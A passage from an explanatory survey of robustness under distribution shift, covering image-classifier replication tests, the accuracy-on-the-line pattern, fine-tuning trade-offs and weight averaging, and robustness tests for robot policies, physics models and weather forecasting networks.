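Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models barely changed. This suggests that years of tuning had not fitted the models to the old test images, as some suspected. If it had, the newest models, which had had the most tuning, should have gained on the old images without gaining much on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

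The choice of photographs turned out to matter more. For every image, the researchers knew what share of the workers had picked it as an example of its category. They built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

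The main results come from the set at 73% because the original images averaged 71% in the same exercise. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs of the same objects changed accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet, a landmark early network.

Some of the 11.8 points may come from an imperfect match in difficulty between the new and original images. As few as ten workers judged each new image. If eight of ten happened to pick a photograph that only 65% of workers in general would pick, the researchers treated it as easier than it was. If the pool held more unclear photographs than clear ones, such errors would make the new images harder overall than the researchers intended. But a small experiment on CIFAR-10 found that the new images hardest for the models were not significantly harder for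 people, which suggests that the models are brittle.

### The accuracy line

When researchers plot each model's accuracy on changed data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a line. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on several datasets for *Accuracy on the Line* (2021).

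Accuracy can't go above 100%, but a straight line through raw percentages eventually would, so Miller and colleagues rescale both axes with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near the ends, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain.

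The figures that Recht and colleagues published are enough to try it out. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet test and 44.0% on the new one, which convert to 0.16 and −0.15. The best model's 82.9% and 72.2% convert to 0.95 and 0.59. The line through these two points is

new = 0.94 × old − 0.305.

ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the old test, which converts to 0.78 on the scale used for the line. The line gives 0.43 for the new test, which converts back to 66.7%. The network's measured accuracy on the new test was 67.0%.

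A proper fit uses many models. Taori and colleagues used 78 that nobody had designed for robustness, and a very similar rescaling. They write β(x) for the accuracy on changed data that the line predicts for a model with familiar accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above the line,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the familiar test and acc₂ is accuracy on the changed one. ResNet-152 has an effective robustness of about 0.3 points on the rough line above, which is well within sampling error.

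Subtracting the prediction helps separate a model's robustness from its general accuracy, since both affect its score on changed data. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy drops from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the changed data only because it started higher, and it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. The line shows the score on changed data that would be expected of any model with the same accuracy on the original data.

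For many changes, the line fits the results very closely. Miller and colleagues report an R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, of 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same lines as deep networks. Making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the same line.

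This is good evidence against a general trade-off, which would make the line slope downwards. Across these models, higher accuracy on familiar images came with higher accuracy on changed ones. But the models were still less accurate on changed images, and raising a model above the line proved hard. In tests by Taori and colleagues, most techniques for making models robust had little or no effect on robustness to natural changes. Across models, robustness to artificial distortions such as blur and noise was also only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

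Adversarial training shows why effective robustness alone is not enough. In one test, Taori and colleagues used short video clips to compare a model's accuracy on a central frame with its accuracy on the worst of the surrounding frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the worst frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without the technique. Their accuracy dropped less because it was lower on the central frames to begin with.

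Training on far more images helped with several kinds of change, but not reliably. In the best case on the rebuilt ImageNet test, a model trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another model trained on the same images did slightly worse than the line predicted.

Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each classifier has a single skill s and each image a single difficulty t, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², overall accuracy is

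Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

A new test set has a different μ and σ, which changes the slope and height of the line but leaves every classifier on it. This explanation works only if one number is enough to describe a classifier. Describing the cow and camel classifiers takes two numbers, one for how well they judge shape and one for how much they rely on the background, so classifiers with the same held-out score can perform very differently on photos taken at a beach.

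The line fits badly or disappears under some known changes. With ordinary random noise on CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital.

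### Inverse correlations, and how to miss them

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger comparison in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on a new task (fine-tuning), and tested them on familiar and changed images. The comparison covered 172 pairs of datasets and more than 31,000 networks.

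Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on changed images rose clearly with accuracy on familiar images in only some of the pairs of image sets. In other pairs, the networks were almost equally accurate on familiar images but very different on changed ones, or all of them did badly on changed images, or there was no pattern. In no pair did accuracy on changed images fall as accuracy on familiar images rose, and they wrote that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". They concluded that maximising accuracy on familiar images is still a good strategy for improving accuracy on changed ones.

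In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues replied in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that accuracy on new data does sometimes fall as accuracy on familiar data rises, and that the way earlier studies chose their models had hidden this. They used Camelyon17, one of the datasets Wenzel and colleagues had tested. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, recording both accuracies after each pass. In nearly all ten networks, further passes raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

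With ordinary training this effect was small, and in some cases visible only on an enlarged plot. To get a wider range of models, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. The effect was clear in these sets, where accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy on familiar data, then peaked and fell as accuracy on familiar data kept rising.

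Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets. These experiments used only well-known training methods, so the pattern is not confined to the training method described above. One of the four was Waterbirds, whose makers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. In another, a small language model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects, and the data had changed naturally over time.

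An earlier version of the paper, by Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), contains a proof for linear models that helps to explain the result. Adding a feature that is correlated with the answer only in the training setting always lowers the model's error in that setting. It can raise or lower the error in a new setting, depending on how the feature behaves there.

Both studies can be right about the models they plotted. Suppose network A scores 93% at familiar hospitals and 70% at a new one after one pass through the data, and 95% and 66% after ten. Network B scores 95% and 80% after one pass, and 97% and 76% after ten. As each network trains, its accuracy rises two points at familiar hospitals and falls four points at the new one. Someone who plots only the finished networks sees 95% with 66% and 97% with 76%, a rising line. Similarly, when Teney and colleagues kept only their networks with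 ten passes and put all ten starting points on one plot, the falling pattern disappeared and the points formed the vertical stripe that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Before their main comparison, Wenzel and colleagues also tried many learning rates and training lengths on part of the data, then kept four combinations that included the best performers for each type of network. This may have excluded models with mediocre accuracy on familiar data but unusually good accuracy on changed data. Finding out how common the trade-off is would require repeating the large comparison, recording both accuracies after every pass through the training data, plotting each network separately, and including models that developers would normally reject. Teney and colleagues say that the frequency of the trade-off is difficult to estimate.

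The best methods on Camelyon17, which build in knowledge about the task, are more accurate on both familiar and new hospitals than any model in their experiments, so the trade-off they found isn't a limit set by the task. They showed that among the models one training procedure can produce, the most accurate on familiar data need not be the most accurate on changed data.

Developers need labelled images from outside the training source to judge when to stop training, and both studies support this. Wenzel and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on some changed datasets predicted its accuracy on another changed dataset better than its accuracy on images from the training source did.

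*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar pattern in two models that take both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It fine-tuned them on mixtures of ordinary images and images on which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. As the share of shortcut-breaking images rose, both models improved on such images, including those with kinds of shortcut absent from the fine-tuning, but got worse on ordinary ones. We would expect this if the models had been using shortcuts to do well on ordinary images. However, some of the loss may reflect less training on ordinary images, since their share fell as the other rose.

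### Does confidence fall on unfamiliar images?

A brittle system would be much less dangerous if it warned users when it was likely to be wrong. Low confidence in a classifier's answer looks like such a warning. The network gives each category a probability, and the largest is its confidence in its answer. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

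Testers measure calibration error by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a network classifies every photograph with 90% confidence and gets 90% right, its calibration error is zero. If fog cuts its accuracy to 60% but its confidence stays at 90%, the error is 30 percentage points.

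*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured the accuracy and calibration of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks under 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Both got worse as the distortions got stronger. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides a network's raw scores by a single number that developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on familiar and lightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion. The number is fitted to the held-out images, and the method does not adjust it when the images change.

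Ensembles performed best on the image benchmarks with strong distortions. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights. Networks that give the same answer on familiar images may make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit. The advantage did not come from size alone, since a single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion.

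Ovadia and colleagues also gave images of other things to networks trained on handwritten digits, so none of the possible labels was correct. Under most methods, the networks still assigned labels with high confidence.

One reason confidence can stay high may be that the features the classifier uses are still familiar. A classifier that uses only the background labels the cow on the beach a "camel" with 95% confidence because many of its training images contained sand.

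### Detecting unfamiliar images and abstaining

A system can abstain by passing a case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the background classifier would still label the cow a camel. The classifier that weighs both cues would have only 68% confidence, so it would pass the photograph to a person. Abstention is therefore useful to the extent that the system has low confidence when it is wrong, which developers have to check on changed images as well as familiar ones.

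Another approach is a separate detector that scores how unlike the training data an input is. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, a detector might flag 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of the images in use are unfamiliar, then out of 10,000 images it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. About five in six alarms would be false, and staff who notice this may start to ignore them.

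High accuracy on familiar data does not indicate that a model will be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 500 models for accuracy on familiar data, accuracy under distribution shift, resistance to attack, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. These five properties were largely independent of each other, apart from a few links that seemed specific to one dataset, so developers have to test each one separately. Improving one property did not generally worsen the others, which is mildly encouraging about trade-offs. More training data, ensembles and fine-tuning from large pretrained models all raised the combined score.

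Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they contain a familiar shortcut. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) built tests of this kind. In one, a classifier learns about hair from photographs in which hair and gender are correlated, and the detector then has to flag bald men, who have no hair to classify but do have the other features the classifier may have learned to use. In another, the background matches the label in either 50% or 90% of the training images. With two backgrounds, a 50% match carries no information, so the comparison isolates the effect of the shortcut. A detector's success on images that have nothing in common with the training data, such as letters shown to a digit classifier, doesn't show that it would pass these tests, because the features it uses to flag a letter may look normal in a photograph of a bald man.

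### What benchmark shifts leave out

The line is based on models from 2021 or earlier and on changes for which somebody had already collected and labelled images. Taori and colleagues say they covered only a few of the possible changes and did not test how well the data represents different demographic groups. Wenzel and colleagues assumed that the categories stay the same, so their results do not cover a camera that photographs a new species.

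Cleaning the data also removes some of the difficulty. *WildIng* (2026) tests animal recognition on photographs from automatic cameras in the African savanna and the southwestern United States, a large and realistic change. But its African images come only from photographs with a single animal, cropped to the area where a separate program detected it with a confidence above 0.7. Cameras in the field also record herds, as well as animals that such a program would miss.

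Some tests are hard mainly for the model used to build them. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on such a test may reflect how its makers chose the images more than it reflects general robustness.

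Benchmarks don't measure how often a change occurs in use. A classifier with 95% accuracy in clear weather and 60% in fog is right 94.3% of the time if 2% of its images are foggy, and 81% of the time if 40% are. The benchmark provides both accuracies, but the share of foggy images has to come from data on the place where the system will be used. Average accuracy also counts every error equally, so confusing two breeds of dog lowers the score as much as missing a tumour.

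## Broadly trained models before and after training on one task

Plotting hundreds of image classifiers on one chart mixes the effects of architecture, data and training method. A more direct test of the trade-off is to measure a model's accuracy on familiar and changed cases after its initial training on broad data (pretraining), then fine-tune it on one task and measure it again. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture and starts from the pretrained weights, so any change in robustness must come from the fine-tuning.

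CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, suits this test because it can classify images before any fine-tuning. It learned from captioned images on the web to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a program compares its list with those for captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest match. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured a large CLIP model before and after fine-tuning all its weights on ImageNet:

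| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 89.0% | 79.8% |
| Sketches | 60.9% | 57.9% |
| Objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet) | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified | 77.7% | 65.4% |

The model gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost an average of 4.8 points on the five changed sets. It improved on the rebuilt ImageNet test, which closely imitates the original, and got worse on the other four. Such a trade-off in plain accuracy hardly ever appeared in the large comparisons of finished models.

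Sketches count as unfamiliar here only because they differ from the images in ImageNet. The web contains many sketches, so CLIP had probably learned from many captioned ones before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that training on one task can destroy breadth a model already has.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on changed images beyond what its accuracy on familiar images would predict. Many of the networks came from Google's Big Transfer family, and the most broadly trained of these had learned from JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

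On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the pretrained networks' effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and vanished by the end. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. The largest pretrained network still kept some on ObjectNet and on the renditions.

A model can lose its effective robustness while its accuracy on changed images improves. On the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, 60% accuracy on ImageNet corresponds to about 47% on the rebuilt test, and 80% corresponds to about 69%. Suppose a network scores 60% and 51% early in fine-tuning, then 80% and 69% at the end. Its effective robustness has fallen from four points to zero, but its accuracy on the changed images has risen by 18 points. The networks in the study followed this pattern. The CLIP results are stronger evidence of a trade-off because accuracy on changed images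 fell.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether networks lose robustness during fine-tuning because they forget what they learned in pretraining. They took ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network kept no more of its effective robustness than it had without them, so preserving accuracy on the old task was not enough to preserve robustness on the new one.

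Larger and more varied pretraining data raised peak robustness, but such data doesn't necessarily leave a more robust model at the end of fine-tuning. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that, after ordinary fine-tuning, models pretrained on the largest collections were less robust than models pretrained on smaller ones. The former had more robustness to lose, but this doesn't fully explain the result, since some models pretrained on a smaller collection started out about as robust and lost less.

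### How fine-tuning distorts features

In an image classifier, the lower layers turn an image into features, which are numbers that describe it, and the last layer, or head, turns the features into an answer. Developers who adapt a pretrained network to a new task usually attach a new head with random weights. They can then train only the head or every layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why training every layer can do harm.

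A small example similar to theirs has two inputs. The first, x₁, is a trait of an animal as it appears in photographs, and the second, x₂, is the same trait as it appears in sketches. The right answer is y = 20x₁ + 20x₂. Pretraining has produced the feature h = 3x₁ + 3x₂, which is perfect because y is always 20/3 times h. The head multiplies h by one weight, v, which starts at 0. All the fine-tuning examples are photographs, so x₂ is 0 in every one.

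If developers train only the head, v rises to 20/3 and the answers are right for sketches as well as photographs. If they train both layers:

1. The answers are too low at first, so training raises v.
2. Once v is above zero, a larger weight on x₁ inside the feature also lowers the loss, so training raises that too.
3. The weight on x₂ is multiplied by zero in every example. Changing it makes no difference to the loss, so it stays at 3.
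4. With very small steps, v² and the square of the weight on x₁ grow by the same amount, here 16. Training stops at v = 4 and h = 5x₁ + 3x₂.

The network now computes 20x₁ + 12x₂. Its output is correct for photographs but 40% too low for sketches, because training changed only one half of the feature and fitted the head to that half. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

It suggests fixing this by training the head first and then the whole network. In the example, v is already 20/3 when the second stage begins, so the loss is zero and no parameters change.

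For linear networks, Kumar and colleagues prove that when every layer is fine-tuned, the error on changed cases stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. The proof assumes good pretrained features, a starting head far from the right one, and changed cases that vary in ways the training data does not. They also prove that if the pretrained features are slightly wrong, training every layer gives lower error on familiar cases than training only the head, because it can correct the features there. In this setting, that gain comes with lower accuracy on changed cases.

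They then tested real networks on ten distribution shifts. In one, the networks learned to recognise bears from black bears and sloth bears, and the changed images showed brown and polar bears. In another they learned to classify satellite images of North America and were tested on Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

| What developers trained | Familiar images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
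| Every layer | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then every layer | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head gave better results than training every layer on eight of the ten changed test sets. The two exceptions were the rebuilt tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely copy the familiar data, and the theory predicts this for small changes. Even when the researchers used the changed images to choose when to stop training, training every layer reached 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for the head alone.

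The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one set of animal photographs, training every layer moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of changed images by 0.0167. The features of changed images moved less, as predicted, but in the toy example the features for sketches don't move at all. Training the head first made both movements about 20 times smaller, which fits the theory better.

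A badly chosen head can't be the only cause either. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning CLIP with a good head, built from the captions, and the model still lost accuracy on changed images. Training the head first also didn't remove the trade-off everywhere. On the satellite images, it raised accuracy in Africa and Europe from 32.0% to 36.8% but lowered it in North America from 56.5% to 51.8%. Kumar and colleagues suggest the pretrained features may have been poor for that task.

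### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no further training. If θ₀ is the list of all the model's weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the list afterwards, they use

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and another from −0.4 to 0, then α = 0.5 gives 0.4 and −0.2, and α = 0.25 gives 0.3 and −0.3. The result is one network of the original size, so it costs no more to run.

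Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line from the pretrained weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ₁. There was little reason to expect this, since averaging two networks that started from different random weights gives a network no better than guessing. Fine-tuning differs in that it starts from the pretrained weights, but they leave open why accuracy stays high along the line.

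Averaging the weights is easier to understand when developers fine-tune only the head, because it then amounts to averaging the two models' scores. Suppose that for a sketch of a lemon, the original model gives "lemon" a score of 8 and "tennis ball" 3, while the fine-tuned model gives them 4 and 5. The averages are 6 and 4, so the answer is "lemon". For an unusual photograph of a lemon, the original model might give 4 and 5 and the fine-tuned model 9 and 2. The averages are then 6.5 and 3.5, so the answer is again "lemon". This works if the model that is better at a kind of image also has a wider gap between its top scores on those images. Wortsman and colleagues found that, on most of their test sets, the original model had the wider gap on changed images and the fine-tuned model had it on ImageNet.

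With every layer fine-tuned and α = 0.5, the averaged CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the changed sets. It beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on all six test sets. Sending half the images to each model at random would have given 81.4% and 71.0%.

The averaged model avoids the trade-off between the two models it came from. Neither the task nor the architecture forced the fine-tuned model to lose accuracy on sketches, since another setting of the same weights is better on both ImageNet and sketches. A small trade-off remains in the choice of α. The best α for ImageNet gives 87.1% and the best for the changed sets gives 77.4%, so α = 0.5 falls short by 0.3 and 0.5 points. The averaged model is still about ten points less accurate on changed images than on ImageNet.

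When a smaller CLIP model was fine-tuned at two different learning rates, which control the size of each training step, its ImageNet accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points, but its accuracy on changed images differed by up to 8 points. Developers who look only at familiar images would miss most of this difference. This is an example of underspecification, caused here by an ordinary tuning decision.

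Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to language models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. The aim was to combine the varied answers a model gives early in fine-tuning with the higher first-try accuracy it reaches later. This is a different benefit from robustness to changed inputs.

### Robots trained on one task

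A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. To build many recent policies, developers take a model pretrained on images, text and recorded robot movements and fine-tune it on human demonstrations of a task. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared a policy before and after fine-tuning, using LIBERO, a simulator with 130 tasks for a robot arm. They pretrained the policy on 117 of the tasks and fine-tuned it on one new task at a time, such as putting a pot on a stove, with about 45 demonstrations.

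As fine-tuning went on, the policy got steadily worse at the old tasks. It improved at the new task up to a point, then got worse at that too, even in the layout from the demonstrations. At every stage it did much worse when the researchers moved objects, added distracting ones or changed the background. Tuning the learning rate and the length of training did not prevent this.

Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning also helped here. The averaged policies did better than both the original and the fine-tuned policies on changed versions of the new task, and they kept much of the old skill. On real robot arms that wiped whiteboards and put plates in a rack, the reported success rate in unfamiliar settings averaged about 40% higher than with the best earlier fine-tuning methods. The researchers chose α by testing on one changed scene and then measured success on others, so their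 method needs some cases from outside the training conditions. For CLIP, a fixed α = 0.5 worked without them.

Broad pretraining has not made finished robot policies reliable. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 of them on eight LIBERO tasks, under 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is moving. In ordinary conditions, the policies succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time. Changes made beforehand cut each policy's average success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes made during the task cut it by 17 to 33.

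When testers removed the object a policy was supposed to pick up, the policy still made the grasping motion, and it moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with meaningless text. The policy seems to have learned a shortcut, namely where to reach in a familiar scene, although the benchmark's developers caution that such examples do not prove memorisation.

Robustness also depended heavily on the kind of change. Rewording the instruction did little harm to most policies. One change to how the robot carried out its movements left 15 of the 17 policies with success rates of 5% or less, but the other two managed 72% and 87%, so the tasks were still possible. Combined changes could be far worse than single ones. Five policies each succeeded at least 69% of the time under either of two changes alone, but only 9% to 13% under both. This last result needs caution because a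 success rate near one in eight would also occur if the combination made seven of the eight tasks impossible.

Further training on changed scenes helped, but unevenly. The researchers fine-tuned one policy, π₀.₅, on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks, with five kinds of change. Its average success on the test tasks under the same kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Over two-thirds of that gain came from scenes with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a moved camera, success reached only 20.8%.

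*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests only finished policies, so it cannot show how much robustness fine-tuning removed. However, it includes versions of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, that differ in their fine-tuning. In ordinary conditions, the standard version succeeded 97.1% of the time, while a version fine-tuned more broadly, on all four groups of LIBERO tasks jointly, succeeded 92.5% of the time. Under changes made beforehand, their success rates were nearly equal, at 58.9% and 59.3%.

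### Physics models trained on many equations

Physics allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can use a simulator to vary one condition at a time and compute the right answer. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five kinds of model that forecast how a physical system, such as a fluid or a wave, will develop. Each model saw five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten. For each kind, the researchers compared a medium-sized network trained from scratch with small, medium and large networks pretrained on many equations. They used eight families of equations and tested each network on 25 combinations of starting-state complexity and amount of change between frames, only three of which appeared in training.

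To measure brittleness, they divided a network's error in a changed condition by its own average error in the familiar ones. When the amount of change between frames went outside the training range, with or without an unfamiliar starting state, the average ratio was

- 3.24 for networks trained from scratch;
- 4.22 for small pretrained networks;
- 6.28 for large pretrained networks.

A network can have a higher ratio than another and still make smaller errors. If one network's error goes from 0.10 to 0.40 and another's from 0.05 to 0.30, the second has the higher ratio but the lower error in both conditions. Chu and colleagues report that larger or pretrained networks often reduced error more in familiar conditions than in changed ones, which raises the ratio without any loss of robustness in absolute terms. A few extreme cases also raise the averages considerably. For changes in speed alone,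 the mean ratio over all networks was about 4.8, but the median was 1.9.

Pretraining on many equations gave medium-sized networks no general advantage in plain error. With errors averaged over all 25 conditions, pretrained networks had higher error than those trained from scratch in 15 of 40 combinations of model and equation, and pretraining increased error by 2.3% on average. On one equation, the pretrained model Poseidon had 38% less error than its counterpart trained from scratch, but on another it had almost three times as much. The second difference is less serious than it sounds because most models had tiny errors on that equation.

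Changing the mix of training data had a similar effect to pretraining. With more complex simulations in the mix, average error fell slightly in every group of conditions. It fell from 0.240 to 0.224 in familiar conditions and from 0.436 to 0.424 when the speed of change was unfamiliar. But the ratio for unfamiliar speeds rose from 4.33 to 4.98, so someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the better data had made the models worse.

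### Specialists and generalists on unfamiliar cases

The most careful direct comparison comes from robotics researchers at the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compares three policies on each test task: a generalist pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, the same generalist after fine-tuning on the test task, and a specialist of the same design trained on that task from scratch. In the real-world trials, the policies ran in random order, and the people running the trials did not know which policy was in control.

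On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the pretraining, with 200 attempts at most of them, the fine-tuned generalist compared with the specialist as follows:

| Result | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generalist clearly better | 3 tasks | 10 tasks |
| No clear difference | 12 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Specialist clearly better | 1 task | 1 task |

Both policies finished their training on the single task, so narrow final training does not by itself explain the specialist's brittleness. The fine-tuned generalist also had broader training beforehand, which helped most when conditions changed. The evidence for that pattern was weaker on real robots, where the fine-tuned generalist was clearly better in two of three tests under ordinary conditions and two of five under changed conditions.

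Without fine-tuning, the generalist had no such advantage. In simulation under ordinary conditions, it was clearly better than the specialist on three tasks and worse on four. Under changed conditions, it was better on four and worse on two. In eight tests on real robots, it was never clearly better and was worse in three. Dalla Riva's theorem allows for a generalist that matches every specialist, but this one did not match them all. An error in preparing the pretraining data, which the team discovered only after the tests, may be part of the reason.

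Fine-tuning could also cause failures that the average results would not predict. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned generalist succeeded in only 33.5% of attempts under ordinary conditions, far less than either of the other policies. In 89 of those 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position, which did not happen under changed conditions. The statistics account for variation between attempts but not between training runs, so repeating the fine-tuning might have produced a policy without this fault, or with a different one.

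### Systems trained from scratch

Many special-purpose systems were never broadly trained, so they have no broader earlier version to compare with. A Go program that has learned only from Go starts with random weights, and its earlier versions are just weaker players. When fine-tuning damages CLIP's ability to recognise sketches, the model loses something it gained from broad pretraining, which a network trained only on ImageNet photographs never had.

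The networks that Andreassen and colleagues trained from random weights, for example, had no significant effective robustness that stopping sooner could have recovered. Averaging the earlier and later models also does not help unless the earlier one can already do the task. Before-and-after tests therefore cannot show whether a system trained from scratch lost robustness in becoming accurate. To find out, we would need to compare systems that are equally accurate on the familiar task but learned from narrower or broader data.

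## Weather models tested on record-breaking events

In one experiment, researchers trained copies of a weather-forecasting network with and without severe tropical storms in the data. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary weather worldwide, but those trained without severe storms from any region could not forecast the worst ones. A larger study then found that leading learned models did worse than a physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. Several papers from later in 2026 dispute what that result means, and attribute part of it to the kind of forecast the models were built to make and part to the scoring.

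### Learned and physics-based forecasts

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move, in short time steps. Researchers usually treat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model as the standard to beat. Its HRES forecast is a single high-resolution run. Its ensemble has 50 runs that start from slightly different states, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

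In a learned model, a neural network M replaces the equations. Its input x(t) lists temperatures, winds, pressures and other quantities at every point of a global grid, and its output is the state a few hours later,

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ),

where θ stands for the weights. With a step of six hours, feeding the output back in 20 times gives a five-day forecast. Developers mostly train these networks on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. A finished network can run at least 10,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

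Record-breaking weather is a natural out-of-distribution test that doesn't require blurring images or altering simulations, and a warming climate adds more hot cases every year. The equations of motion still hold when a record is broken, whereas a neural network relies only on its training examples. But a local record may not be very unfamiliar to a network trained on data from the whole globe. A temperature of 40 °C was new to Britain in July 2022 but common in many other places.

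### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made a test in which they controlled what was unfamiliar. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- all the data;
- the data without any moment at which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) somewhere in the tropics, which roughly removes tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and cuts the data by a quarter;
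- the data with the same amount removed at random, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- two versions without strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

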